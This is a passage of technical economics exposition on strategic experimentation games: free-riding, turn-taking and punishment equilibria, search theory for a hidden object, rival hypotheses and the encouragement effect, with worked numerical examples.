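The argument works backwards from the end. Player 1 gets no help there, so player 1's value is that of a lone player, V(p). Player 2 pays nothing and learns from player 1's trials. In the running example (λ = 1, r = 0.25, g = 2, s = 1), player 2's value is

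F(p) = 1 + 0.8p - 0.16(1 - p)(Ω(p)/5)^0.25,

which is higher than V(p) at every belief between 1/6 and 1/2. By the earlier best-response rule, a player whose partner is at full effort wants to work only if their own value exceeds s + (s - gp), which is 2 - 2p here. Player 2's value reaches that level at a belief of 0.384, where both equal 1.233. Above that belief, player 2 wants to work whatever player 1 does. But player 1's value there is only 1.139, so player 1 would rather pause while player 2 works. Player 1 therefore can't be working at every belief above 1/6, as a cut-off strategy would require.

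The player who free-rides later is more willing to work earlier. While player 2 watches, player 2's value is s plus the return on player 1's effort, so the higher that value is, the more information is worth to player 2.

The simplest equilibrium has a single swap. Starting from a belief of 1/2 and without a breakthrough, the players go through these stages:

| Belief | Who works | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
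| 0.5 to 0.413 | Both | 0.18 years |
| 0.413 to 0.384 | Player 2 | 0.12 years |
| 0.384 to 0.167 | Player 1 | 1.14 years |

Player 1 pauses for about six weeks, then works alone for more than a year. As a result, player 1 gets 1.284 a year, less than the 1.293 each player gets in the symmetric equilibrium. Player 2 gets 1.350, more than the 1.338 each would get under the joint plan. The average is 1.317, so the pair together does better than in the symmetric equilibrium.

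### Sharing the work more evenly

The players can take turns working through the long last stretch. At low beliefs, where both values are below 2 - 2p, each player's best reply is to watch if the other works and to work if the other watches. They can therefore swap roles at any beliefs in that range, which gives a large family of equilibria.

If the number of swaps is finite, one player has the last turn. That player gets no help afterwards and quits when the belief falls to 1/6, so all these equilibria have the same amount of experimentation but differ in speed. Both players work together only when both values are above 2 - 2p, and the player with the lower value reaches that level last. Sharing the burden raises the lower value, so both work over a wider range of beliefs, and Keller and colleagues prove that this raises the total payoff. If the players swap so often that their payoffs are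 nearly equal, both keep working until the belief is about 0.399 instead of 0.413. In the running example, this raises the average payoff only slightly, from 1.317 to 1.319. Most of the improvement over the symmetric equilibrium comes simply from having someone work at full effort.

At a belief of 0.25, the two players in the symmetric equilibrium together supply about 0.12 units of effort a year, while a pair taking turns supplies 1. The symmetric pair supplies more effort only at beliefs between about 0.37 and 0.41. Keller and colleagues prove that taking turns gives a higher average payoff at every belief where players in the symmetric equilibrium split their effort. This holds even if only one turn-taker ever works at a time, though in equilibrium both would work at some beliefs. With enough swaps, each player is also better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, except at beliefs very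 close to 1/6.

The same logic applies to larger groups, where the number of players working falls one by one as the belief falls. The assignments can get complicated, though. In the least equal three-player equilibrium, the range of beliefs where two players work splits into four parts, and the working pair changes from one part to the next.

### Ever shorter turns

In all of these equilibria, work stops at 1/6 because some player has a last turn. Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria with no last turn, in which the players swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, and work continues below 1/6.

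Suppose the belief is close to 1/8. A year of full effort costs the worker 1 - 2/8 = 0.75 in income and brings each player an expected gain of about λp(g - s)/r = 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. The worker therefore loses a net 0.25 per year of work, while a watcher gains 0.5. So a player will take a short turn if the partner's next turn is at least half as long. The partner will take that turn in return for one half as long as that, and so on. The lengths of the turns add up to a finite time, so the players swap infinitely many times before the belief reaches 1/8, and then stop.

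For two players, the ratio of each turn to the one before it is

r(s - gp)/[λp(g - s)] - 1,

where p is the belief at which all work stops. It is 0 at the single-player cut-off of 1/6, where a worker needs no reward, and 1 at the joint cut-off of 1/10, where the turns would no longer shrink. Any stopping point strictly between the two is possible. The amount of experimentation can therefore come as close as one likes to the joint optimum of 2.20 units.

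Keller and colleagues compare these equilibria with models in which people contribute to a public good in smaller and smaller steps, and each person stops for good if another fails to contribute. The equilibria in the exponential model need no such explicit threat, because a player who skips a turn leaves the belief where it was, and the partner doesn't start working until the belief has fallen further.

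But only one player works at a time in this final phase, so learning is still too slow. The next table compares payoffs in the running example, starting from a belief of 1/2.

| What the two players do | Belief at which work stops | Years until then | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric equilibrium | 0.167 | never | 1.293 |
| One swap | 0.167 | 1.43 | 1.317 |
| Many swaps, work shared evenly | 0.167 | 1.41 | 1.319 |
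| Infinitely many swaps, work shared evenly | just above 0.1 | about 2 | 1.328 |
| Joint plan | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.338 |

Infinite switching recovers about three quarters of what is lost in the symmetric equilibrium, but it requires the players to swap roles at intervals that shrink to zero, which no real pair of firms or laboratories could do.

### Players of unequal ability

Equal players have to take turns because each is equally tempted to watch the other. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) make one player faster. If the approach is good, player 1 has breakthroughs at rate 1 and player 2 at a lower rate λ2, and every breakthrough is worth the same on average. Player 1 therefore has the lower single-player cut-off. In every Markov equilibrium, player 1 is the last to work and stops at that cut-off.

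If the players' abilities differ enough, there is an equilibrium in which both use cut-offs, with player 2 stopping first and player 1 carrying on alone. A slow partner produces little information, so player 1 gains little by pausing to watch. In the running example a small gap is enough, since any λ2 below about 0.947 will do.

Das and colleagues prove that the cut-off equilibrium, when it exists, gives a higher total payoff than any other Markov equilibrium. In their example, λ2 = 0.9, r = 1.2, s = 1 and g = 2 for player 1. In the cut-off equilibrium, player 2 stops at a belief of 0.492 and player 1 at 0.353. In another equilibrium, player 2 takes a turn alone while the belief falls from 0.450 to 0.39. Player 2 would quit at 0.405 without a partner, and continues only because player 1 will take over at 0.39. During this turn, the slower player works instead of the faster one. The turn also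 makes player 2 less willing to work at higher beliefs, so joint work ends at 0.508 instead of 0.492.

Extra swaps therefore have a less clear benefit when players differ in ability than when they are equal. When the gap in ability is too small for a cut-off equilibrium, extra swaps can extend the range of joint work but delay learning at lower beliefs. Das and colleagues do not establish which equilibrium is best overall in that case.

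They suggest a test using oil exploration. A small local firm should more often wait for a multinational to strike oil first when the multinational has much better drilling technology, a gap they think is more common in developing countries. The result also holds when the players learn equally fast but a good approach pays one of them more. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, find the same when the safe alternative pays one player more. The player with the better safe alternative experiments less, which they offer as a reason innovations often come from startups.

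### Rewards and punishments

So far every player's effort has depended on the belief alone. In the game Hörner and colleagues study, players choose between full effort and none at short, regular intervals. They can also react to what others did and punish someone who holds back.

Their equilibria usually have two modes. In the normal mode, everybody works as long as the belief is above a low threshold. In the punishment mode, everybody stops unless the belief is close to 1. If one player deviates from the normal mode, all players switch to the punishment mode. If one player deviates during the punishment, it continues. Otherwise a public random draw decides when the group returns to normal, and the prospect of returning compensates players for stopping at beliefs where working would be worthwhile. Nobody has to treat the deviator differently, and Hörner and colleagues prove that, in the limit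 of short intervals, no more elaborate scheme gives a higher average payoff than the best of these equilibria or a lower one than the worst.

The worst punishment leaves a player with the payoff of working alone. In the running example at a belief of 1/3, two players who both work until the belief falls to 1/6 each expect 1.142 a year, and a lone player expects 1.091. Losing the partner's help lowers a player's payoff by 0.051 a year, or about 0.2 over the whole future. Holding back for a month saves less than 0.03 in income, so at that belief the threat of losing the partner's help is more than enough to deter it. The threat weakens as the belief nears the point where everybody stops, because there is less help left to lose.

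What happens near the joint cut-off depends on how the players learn. In Bolton and Harris's model, where payoffs are Brownian, suppose the belief is just above that cut-off. If the others respond to a deviation by stopping, the deviator's best reply is to stop too, since a lone player would have quit long before the belief fell this low. A player who holds back therefore ends all experimentation, so each player, like the group, weighs the cost of one player's effort against the benefit of everybody's.

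The punishment must also exceed the saving from holding back when the intervals are very short. Holding back for an interval of length Δ saves an amount proportional to Δ. Under Brownian noise, the belief moves up or down by an amount proportional to the square root of Δ, so there is always a fair chance that it will rise and make continued cooperation valuable. Hörner and colleagues show that the expected loss from ending cooperation is at least of order Δ^(3/4), which shrinks more slowly than Δ and equals ten times Δ when Δ = 1/10,000. For short enough intervals the loss therefore exceeds the saving, and equilibrium payoffs approach those of the joint plan. Bolton and Harris found inefficient free-riding in this same model, so that inefficiency comes from the restriction to Markov strategies.

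### When one breakthrough says too much

If the players learn only from breakthroughs, the saving and the loss are both proportional to Δ, and the outcome depends on how informative a breakthrough is. Let a good approach yield breakthroughs at rate λ1 and a bad one at a lower rate λ0. A breakthrough then raises the belief from p to

j(p) = λ1p/[λ1p + λ0(1 - p)].

Close to the threshold, a lack of breakthroughs makes everybody stop, whether or not somebody held back. The players can punish a deviator only if a breakthrough arrives. The lowest threshold p that they can sustain in equilibrium satisfies

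NΛ[V_N(j) - s] - (N - 1)Λ[V_1(j) - s] = r·c(p),

where Λ = λ1p + λ0(1 - p) is the rate of breakthroughs per player at work, V_N(j) is a player's value after a breakthrough if the group keeps cooperating, V_1(j) is a lone player's value at the same belief, and c(p) is the opportunity cost of effort. The first term is the expected gain when all N players work. The second is what a player who held back would still get from the others' breakthroughs, even after the worst punishment.

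At the joint cut-off p, if j(p) is at or below the single-player cut-off, then V_1(j) = s and the second term vanishes. This leaves the condition for the joint optimum, so the players can achieve it. If j(p) is above the single-player cut-off, a breakthrough makes the deviator optimistic enough to continue alone, which weakens the punishment, so the group stops too early.

Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players, λ1 = 1, λ0 = 0.2, r = 1, s = 1 and breakthroughs worth 1.5. The joint cut-off is a belief of 0.270. A breakthrough there raises the belief to about 0.65, above the single-player cut-off of 0.455, so the joint optimum cannot be attained. In the best equilibrium, everyone works at full effort until the belief falls to 0.399. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, all work stops at 0.450, just below the single-player cut-off. The joint optimum is never attainable when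 λ0 is at most λ1/N, and it becomes easier to attain with more players or more patient ones.

In the exponential model λ0 is zero, so one breakthrough raises the belief to 1, after which V_N and V_1 both equal g. The condition then reduces to λp(g - s) = r(s - gp), which is the single-player cut-off, whatever the number of players. Punishment therefore makes the players work fast but not persist longer. The resulting payoff of 1.327 is slightly below the 1.328 limit for infinite switching, which has more total effort at a lower speed.

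The two-mode equilibrium has to be modified here, because near the cut-off neither a success nor a failure leaves room for punishment. When intervals are short, the game has two symmetric equilibria at beliefs just above the cut-off, and players randomize in both. Hörner and colleagues let past behaviour determine which one the players follow, and the small difference between the two supports larger rewards and punishments at higher beliefs. The range of beliefs where players have to randomize shrinks to zero as the intervals do.

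### Why a fixed trial length matters

In the exponential model, players can thus keep experimenting almost to the joint cut-off if they can switch infinitely often in continuous time. They can't go past the single-player cut-off if they make decisions at fixed intervals, even though they may use any strategy.

When results are public and time is discrete, the total number of trials two players make can be compared with the number K that a lone player would make if none succeeded. If the two players choose simultaneously in each period, as in the model of Heidhues and colleagues, every Nash equilibrium has a total of K - 1, K or K + 1 trials when none succeeds. The extra trial can occur because both players may make the last trial together. The total is K - 1 only when a lone player would be indifferent about the last trial. If the players alternate, as in the benchmark of Renault and colleagues,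 the total is exactly K, except for starting beliefs that land exactly on the cut-off.

The proof by Heidhues and colleagues also covers players who randomize. Suppose somebody works with positive probability at a belief below the single-player cut-off. That trial loses money on its own, so the player must expect later help if it fails. Somebody must then be willing to work at a still lower belief, for the same reason, and so on. Each failure lowers the odds that the approach is good by a fixed factor, so after finitely many steps the belief falls below the joint cut-off. Nobody works there, because the players would lose on average and at least one of them would do better by quitting. The expected help therefore never comes, so nobody works at any belief below the single-player cut-off. With monthly trials in the running example, the joint plan has only seven more trials than a lone player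 would make, so the argument takes at most seven steps.

This argument doesn't apply to infinite switching because turns can become arbitrarily short in continuous time, so there is no last turn from which to start. If trials have a minimum length, however short, there is a last turn, which is why Hörner and colleagues call these equilibria quirks of continuous time. That seems fair for applications, since a drug trial or an oil well can't shrink without limit.

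Conclusive breakthroughs matter as much as the fixed trial length. Under Brownian noise, the belief can always rise again, so no trial is certain to be the last and the players always have future cooperation to lose. Inconclusive breakthroughs have a similar but weaker effect. The Markov restriction, by contrast, does not affect the total number of trials in the discrete-time game with conclusive breakthroughs, because the theorems cover every Nash equilibrium.

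It does affect when the trials take place. Renault and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the players make all K trials in a row and then stop, but also others with delays. The rule "work whenever the belief is above the single-player cut-off" can fail even here. With monthly trials in the running example, that cut-off is about 0.172, and a single failure from any belief between the cut-off and about 0.184 lowers the belief below the cut-off. If the player whose turn it is makes the trial, nobody works again after a failure. If that player skips, the other faces the same belief and makes the trial instead. Skipping saves the cost of the trial and delays the result only until the other player's turn, so both would like the other to go first.

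The results for short intervals assume that players revise their choices at equally spaced moments, and Hörner and colleagues caution that other ways of dividing time might lead to different predictions. The equations for the best and worst payoffs in continuous time have a solution for any stopping threshold, so they don't by themselves determine how long the players will persist.

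## When only one approach can be right

When approaches are independent, failure on one teaches the player nothing about the others, but approaches can also be rival hypotheses. Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, give the example of two drug companies, one of which thinks a virus causes a certain disease while the other suspects a bacterium. If exactly one of them is right, every failure of the virus theory makes the bacterium more likely. A player can therefore fail for years without becoming pessimistic about both theories, which affects when players give up and how much they free-ride.

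### Looking for something that is in one place

The oldest version of the problem is the search for a lost object. Richardson (1986) recounts in *Search Theory* that the field began during the Second World War with B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group. A submarine is in one of several areas of sea, but the navy doesn't know which and has limited hours to look for it. Hong (2026) reports in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that the theory still underlies the system the US Coast Guard uses to plan rescues.

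Each area is an approach, and exactly one approach is good. Let p_i be the initial belief that approach i is the good one, so that the p_i add up to 1, and let λ_i be its breakthrough rate if it is. The chance that the efforts K_1, ..., K_n bring no success is

S = p_1·exp(-λ_1·K_1) + ... + p_n·exp(-λ_n·K_n).

A little more effort on approach i lowers S at the rate p_i·λ_i·exp(-λ_i·K_i). The player should always work on the approach with the highest rate and, when several tie, divide effort among them to keep their rates equal. Each rate falls as effort on that approach accumulates, so the tangent-line proof for independent approaches works here too. A single plan, which search theorists call uniformly optimal, again gives the best chance of success by every date. Dividing the rate by S gives λ_i times the current belief in approach i, which is its breakthrough hazard. So the player still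 works on the approach with the highest hazard, but failure on one approach now raises the hazards of all the others.

Suppose three approaches have initial beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and λ = 1 for each. The player works on only the first until 0.5·exp(-K) falls to 0.3, which takes ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 years. The player then works on the first two, and finally on all three.

| Work on | Until year | Beliefs at that point | Chance of success by then |
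|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.51 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 20% |
| The first two, equally | 1.32 | 1/3 each | 40% |
| All three, equally | success | 1/3 each | 100% in the end |

In the last stage, beliefs no longer change and the hazard stays at 1/3 per year. Success takes 2.8 years on average, compared with 3 years if the player splits effort equally from the start.

When the rates differ, tied approaches share effort in proportion to 1/λ_i throughout the search. If two approaches are equally likely to be good and have rates 1 and 2, the player works only on the fast one for about 0.35 years, then gives two thirds of the effort to the slow one.

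Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, draws on Koopman's work to justify the exponential form physically, using a search at sea. An aircraft flying at random over one area covers a small part of it in each short stretch, possibly including places it has already covered, so its chance of finding a submarine there doesn't depend on how long it has already flown. The rate of finding the submarine is therefore constant, and the chance of finding it is 1 - exp(-λK). An aircraft that flies in exact parallel strips never covers the same place twice and is certain to find a submarine there after one full sweep, so its crew should finish the most likely area before starting on the next. Navigation errors push real searches towards the random case, and Braga treats the exponential formula as a cautious estimate. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the theory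 beyond the exponential case.

Braga also compares ways of dividing two hours of search among four areas of equal size, which contain the submarine with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An hour of search corresponds to one unit of effort with λ = 1.

| How the searcher divides two hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All in the likeliest area | 35% |
| Equally among all four | 39% |
| In proportion to the probabilities | 44% |
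| Equally between the two likeliest | 44% |
| Equal hazards: 60, 42, 18 and 0 minutes | 46% |

The gain over a sensible rule of thumb is again small, and it depends on the searcher's initial beliefs. Hong gives examples in which another plan is more likely to find the object, given where it actually is. No usable plan can be best wherever the object is, since it would have to put all effort in the right place from the start. But if the searcher gives the right place some initial probability and never stops searching, the chance of success tends to 1.

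### Why the second approach gets its turn sooner

Suppose two approaches have initial beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ = 1. If exactly one is good, the player works on the first for ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 years before starting the second. If the two are independent, as in the earlier example with the same numbers, the player starts the second after 0.81 years.

The wait is shorter when exactly one approach is good because belief in the second rises as belief in the first falls, so the two meet at 0.5 instead of 0.4. The odds on the first approach then fall only from 1.5 to 1, rather than to 0.667, which takes exactly half as much failed effort.

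From then on the player splits effort equally in both cases, but the prospects differ more and more.

| | Success within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent approaches | 0.381 | 0.551 | 0.691 |
| Exactly one is good | 0.406 | 0.640 | 0.867 |

The independent approaches are both bad with probability 0.24, so even an endless search succeeds only 76% of the time. If exactly one is good, the breakthrough hazard never falls below 1/2 per year.

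The Gittins index theorem requires that work on one approach reveal nothing about another. The search for a single hidden object does not meet this condition directly, but Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2020) explain in *Fast or Slow* that it is equivalent to an ordinary bandit problem, an idea they trace to a comment by Kelly. Seen from the start of the search, the chance of succeeding next on approach i is p_i·λ_i·exp(-λ_i·K_i), which depends only on K_i, the effort spent on that approach. The player can treat it as a known reward that shrinks as that effort grows. This no longer works when the player can earn a safe income instead, because how long that income lasts depends on the success of the whole search.

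### When searching costs money

Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, adds a running cost and lets the searcher quit. Suppose that two approaches have the same rate λ, success on either pays R, and searching costs c per year. The searcher then only has to check whether the expected reward from searching for the next instant exceeds its cost, which is true when λR times the belief in the likelier approach exceeds c.

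At a belief of 1/2, this condition is R > 2c/λ. If it holds, the searcher never quits, because equal effort on both approaches keeps the beliefs at 1/2 and continuing stays as attractive as before. If R is smaller, the searcher works only on the likelier approach, quits when the belief in it falls to c/(λR), and never tries the other. With λ = c = 1 and R = 1.8, for example, the searcher quits at a belief of 0.56 and doesn't start if the initial belief is between 0.44 and 0.56.

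When the prizes differ, looking only at the expected return over the next instant can give the wrong answer about whether to start. In one of Iida's examples, approach 1 is good with probability 0.45 and pays 2, and approach 2 is good with probability 0.55 and pays 0.8. Each dollar initially brings in 0.90 on average if spent on approach 1 and 0.98 if spent on approach 2, so neither seems worth starting. The best plan still begins with approach 2, because failure there raises the belief in approach 1, which has the larger prize, from 0.45 to 0.69. It is then worth searching both in parallel until one succeeds. The first stage loses about 0.08 on average, but the whole plan gains about 0.035.

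### A safe alternative and two rival hypotheses

Klein puts the same choice into the exponential model. A player divides effort among hypothesis A, hypothesis B and the safe alternative. Exactly one hypothesis is good, and λ and g are the same whichever it is. Let p be the belief in A, and let K_A and K_B be the total effort spent so far on each hypothesis. Without a breakthrough, the odds on A, p/(1 - p), equal the initial odds times exp(-λ(K_A - K_B)). The odds depend only on the difference between the two efforts, so a player who works equally on both learns nothing until one succeeds.

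The hardest place to continue is a belief of 1/2. A player who splits effort equally there earns g/2 per year on average until a breakthrough, which arrives at rate λ/2, and g per year afterwards. This is worth (r + λ)g/(2r + λ) per year, which exceeds the safe payoff s if

g/s > (2r + λ)/(r + λ).

The condition holds exactly when the single-player cut-off p₁* is below 1/2. One of the two beliefs is always at least 1/2, so under this condition there is always a hypothesis that the player would pursue even if it were the only one available. Klein proves that the player then pursues the likelier hypothesis, splits effort equally once both beliefs reach 1/2, and never uses the safe alternative.

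With r = 0.25 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1.2, below the running example's stakes of 2. At a belief of 1/2, the player's value is 1.67 per year, compared with 1.27 for a player with a single uncertain approach and the same belief in it. The breakthrough always comes, after two years on average.

Learning is complete when beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1. It is always incomplete with a single approach, but with two competing hypotheses an impatient player can learn the truth for certain, because failure on one keeps the other attractive.

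Below the threshold the player may stop searching for good. At g/s = 1.1 the single-player cut-off is 2/3, so the player stays with the safe alternative at all beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3. A player at 1/2 knows that one hypothesis is right and that dividing effort would reveal it in two years on average. But the search costs 0.45 per year in lost income, and its expected gain is only 0.2 per year, because a breakthrough arrives at rate 1/2 and would add 0.1 per year for ever, worth 0.4 today.

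If the belief in A starts at 3/4, this player works on A for about five months and then quits when the belief falls to 2/3, unless A has succeeded. The player learns the truth with probability 1/4. The player never tries B, and Klein points out that the option to do so is worth nothing when the stakes are this low.

### Two players who can each test either hypothesis

Now suppose two players have these options and see each other's efforts and results. A breakthrough shows both which hypothesis is right, and both can use it from then on. If g/s is at least 2(r + λ)/(r + 2λ) and they choose their efforts jointly, both work on the likelier hypothesis, and they split effort equally when the two hypotheses are equally likely. This threshold is 1.11 in the example, lower than a lone player's because two players gain from each discovery.

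The joint plan is an equilibrium if and only if

g/s ≥ 4(r + λ)/(2r + 3λ),

which is about 1.43 in the example. The earlier best-response rule explains where this comes from. When a partner is at full effort on A, a player wants to join in rather than take the safe payoff only if the player's own value is at least s + (s - gp). As the belief in the likelier hypothesis falls, the value falls and this bar rises, so the two are closest at a belief of 1/2. The joint plan is worth (r + 2λ)g/(2(r + λ)) there, and the bar is 2s - g/2. Setting the first at or above the second gives the condition.

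With g = 2, s = 1 and a belief of 1/2, the joint plan is worth 1.8, above the threshold of 1, so neither player wants to leave the search to the other. With g = 1.3, the plan is worth 1.17, below the threshold of 1.35, so each would rather earn the safe payoff while the partner searches.

With a single shared approach, continued failure lowers the value to the safe payoff s, where players always free-ride. Here, one of the two hypotheses must be true, so the belief in the likelier one never falls below 1/2, and the value never falls below its level at 1/2. If that level is high enough, no player wants to switch to the safe alternative. The players still have to choose between A and B, but their interests agree on that choice.

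| Stakes g/s (r = 0.25, λ = 1) | Lone player | Joint plan | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.11 | May stop without the truth | May stop without the truth | May stop without the truth, inefficient |
| 1.11 to 1.2 | May stop without the truth | Always finds it | Can stop without the truth |
| 1.2 to 1.43 | Always finds it | Always finds it | Always finds it, but inefficiently |
| 1.43 and above | Always finds it | Always finds it | The joint plan is an equilibrium |

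The result that equilibrium always leads to the truth applies to equilibria in which players' values change continuously with beliefs. For the case in the third row, Klein constructs a symmetric equilibrium in which both players keep part of their effort in the safe alternative when beliefs are near 1/2. At g/s = 1.3 and a belief of 1/2, each player puts about 18% of their effort into each hypothesis and 64% into the safe alternative. From there, they take 2.8 years on average to find the truth, compared with one year under the joint plan.

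### Two players with one hypothesis each

Klein and Rady study the same pair of hypotheses, but player 1 can test only A and player 2 can test only B, like the drug companies committed to the virus and the bacterium. When one player has a breakthrough, the other learns that their own hypothesis is false and takes the safe payoff from then on.

This game always has an equilibrium in which each player works when their belief in their own hypothesis is above a cut-off and otherwise takes the safe option. Identical players who share an approach have no such equilibrium, because the same news makes both of them more active. With rival hypotheses, news that encourages one player discourages the other. A player who becomes more confident therefore never learns more from the partner's work, and so has more reason to work.

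A player's best cut-off is the single-player cut-off p₁* if the partner plays safe, and the myopic cut-off s/g, which is based only on current income, if the partner works. While both work and neither succeeds, their beliefs don't change, and neither changes course until the first breakthrough shows which approach is right. Learning slightly more before then wouldn't change what the player does, so the information has no value.

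There are three cases, again with r = 0.25 and λ = 1:

- If g/s is below 1.2, both players use their single-player cut-offs. These lie above 1/2, so at most one player ever works. This is the only Markov equilibrium, and it is efficient.
- If g/s is between 1.2 and 2, there are many equilibria. In the cut-off equilibria, player 1 works above some common belief and player 2 below it, and both work when they reach it. There are also equilibria in which the players swap roles at several beliefs.
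- If g/s is above 2, the only equilibrium has both players using the myopic cut-off, and both work over too narrow a range of beliefs.

At g/s = 2, the border between the last two cases, both players work at the same time in equilibrium only when the belief is exactly 1/2, while under the joint plan both work at every belief between 0.36 and 0.64. If the belief in A is 0.6, both start at once under the joint plan and learn which approach is right after a year on average. In equilibrium, player 2 starts only after player 1 has worked for 0.41 years without success. This delays the answer only if B is right, so the average rises to 1.16 years. Klein and Rady prove that, when the joint plan leads to complete learning, some cut-off equilibrium keeps the expected delay below a third of the time the joint plan takes.

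In every Markov equilibrium, the probability of eventually learning the truth is the same as under the joint plan. It is 1 when g/s is above 1.2 and less than 1 when g/s is below it. The players can't both be pessimistic about their own hypotheses, so when the stakes are high enough for anyone to continue at a belief of 1/2, at least one player is always willing to work alone. Klein and Rady suggest that an adversarial system, as in court cases or medical research, can therefore be good at uncovering the truth. In their calculations over a wide grid of parameters, at least one cut-off equilibrium always achieved more than 86% of the joint plan's gain over the safe payoff.

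The results carry over to three players with one hypothesis each. With N players, learning is complete in every Markov equilibrium if g/s exceeds (Nr + λ)/(r + λ), which is 1.4 for three players and 2.8 for ten. The threshold rises with N because even the most likely of many hypotheses can be quite improbable, so players need a larger prize to pursue it.

### Why high stakes help in one model and hurt in the other

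Low stakes give efficiency when each player has one hypothesis, and high stakes give it when each player can test both.

When each player has only one hypothesis to work on, free-riding requires that both be willing to work at the same belief. At low stakes there is no such belief. The player with the less likely hypothesis wouldn't work anyway, so the other has nobody to rely on. At high stakes, the ranges of beliefs at which the two players are willing to work overlap, and each player then ignores the value of their own work to the other. However high the stakes are, a player stops working once their hypothesis looks unlikely enough.

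When both players can test both hypotheses, they are always in the same position. Whenever one is willing to work, the other is too, so at low stakes each hopes the other will do the work. At high stakes, neither is tempted to play safe, because a player who comes to doubt A can switch to B instead of stopping.

The two joint plans also differ, because a discovery raises the players' combined income by more when both can use it. Joint effort is therefore worthwhile from a threshold of 1.11 in Klein's model and 1.2 in Klein and Rady's. Klein finds it surprising that the players can reach the more ambitious plan on their own. In both models, one player's success takes nothing from the other, unlike in Chatterjee and Evans's research race, where firms compete for the prize.

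Klein and Rady also ask which game players would choose to play. If players first make a permanent choice of hypothesis, one after the other, then in some cases they are sure to choose different hypotheses when the belief is near 1/2. This happens when r/λ = 2 and g/s = 3, for example, and for any r and λ if the stakes are large enough.

### If both hypotheses may be false

If a disease comes from a genetic defect, neither the virus theory nor the bacterium theory leads to a cure. Klein and Rady add this third possibility to their model. When both players work and fail, the ratio of the two beliefs stays the same, but both beliefs fall as the players come to suspect that neither theory is right. The players eventually give up, so learning is then always incomplete.

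In the running example with stakes of 2, suppose each hypothesis is good with probability 0.4 and neither is good with probability 0.2. Both players work until the belief in each hypothesis has fallen to the single-player cut-off of 1/6, which takes ln 8 ≈ 2.08 years. They give up in 30% of cases, and in a third of those one of the hypotheses was good. With the same starting beliefs, the joint plan is identical.

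If one hypothesis starts out much likelier, the other may never be tested. Suppose that A is good with probability 0.7. If B is good with probability 0.1, player 1 works alone for about 1.95 years, until both beliefs are 0.25, and then player 2 joins in. If B is good with probability 0.05, player 1's failures raise the belief in B to only about 0.14 by the time player 1 gives up, so player 2 never starts. Klein and Rady prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the probability of learning the truth is the same as under the joint plan.

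Klein conjectures that when players can test either hypothesis, the joint plan remains an equilibrium if and only if it is initially very unlikely that both hypotheses are wrong. This seems too hopeful, because however small that probability is at first, enough failure on both hypotheses brings both beliefs down to the joint cut-off (1/10 in the running example). At that point, as with a single shared approach, a player whose partner is working would rather stop. The loss may still be small. If both hypotheses are wrong with probability 0.01 and the other two possibilities are equally likely, the players reach the joint cut-off only after six years without success, which happens in a little over 1% of cases.

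## Encouragement: when one player's effort draws more from others

So far, the effort of others has mostly given players a reason to hold back. But players can also work harder because good results would lead others to put in effort sooner. Bolton and Harris first described this encouragement effect.

Suppose only one health authority still uses a new drug and the others have gone back to the old one. Keller and colleagues give two conditions for encouragement to keep that authority using the new drug. Its trials must make the others more likely to return to the drug, and what they then learn must be useful to it. The second condition fails in the exponential model because a cure that brings the others back also proves that the drug works, so the authority has nothing left to learn from them. Encouragement requires news that is good enough to bring others back but leaves some doubt about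 the drug.

### Successes that leave some doubt

In Bolton and Harris's model, a good run of payoffs makes everybody a little more optimistic but never settles whether the risky approach is better, so later results are still useful. Bolton and Harris showed that encouragement occurs in the model's symmetric equilibrium. Keller and Rady proved the same for every Markov equilibrium of their model with inconclusive breakthroughs.

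As before, λ1 and λ0 are the breakthrough rates of a good and a bad approach, and the safe payoff s lies between λ0h and λ1h. A unit of effort without a breakthrough multiplies the odds that the approach is good by exp(-(λ1 - λ0)). If N players choose their efforts jointly, they stop at the belief

p*N = μ(s - λ0h)/((μ + 1)(λ1h - s) + μ(s - λ0h)),

where μ is the positive solution of

r/N + λ0 - μ(λ1 - λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ.

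With λ0 = 0 this gives μ = r/(Nλ1) and the cut-off of the exponential model.

Suppose that a bad approach in the running example also has breakthroughs, at rate 0.2 (so λ1 = 1, λ0 = 0.2, h = 2, s = 1 and r = 0.25). Solving the equations for players who start at a belief of 1/2 and have no breakthrough gives:

| | Belief at which work stops | Total effort by then |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 0.155 | 2.12 |
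| Two players, symmetric equilibrium | 0.148 | 2.18 |
| Two players, joint plan | 0.102 | 2.71 |

At a belief of 0.148, a player gives up 0.363 in income by working for a year. A breakthrough would raise the belief to 0.466, where the value is 1.257 for a lone player and 1.284 for a player with a partner. Breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 0.319, so the expected gain from a year of work is 0.328 for the lone player, which is too little to justify the work, and 0.363 with a partner, which is just enough. In this example, encouragement adds only about three weeks of work, a tenth of the shortfall from the joint plan, and the players never quite finish this extra work.

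The proof for all Markov equilibria is by contradiction. Suppose everybody stopped at the single-player cut-off. One more trial there would cost a player the same as it costs a lone player, so stopping can be optimal only if a breakthrough is worth no more than it is to a lone player. But after a breakthrough all players work again, and each learns from the others for free, so the breakthrough is worth more. Somebody must therefore continue below the cut-off.

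Encouragement also makes it easier to share the work. Keller and Rady show that with inconclusive breakthroughs, a finite number of swaps can make every player better off than in the symmetric equilibrium. This takes infinitely many swaps in the exponential model. Keller and Rady also find in numerical examples that if the last player to work gets a larger share of the gains after a success, work continues to a lower belief, but the players stop working together at a higher belief. They therefore conjecture that no equilibrium gives the highest average payoff at every belief.

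### When no news is good news

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies the opposite case, where players learn from failures of new equipment. In its example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787.

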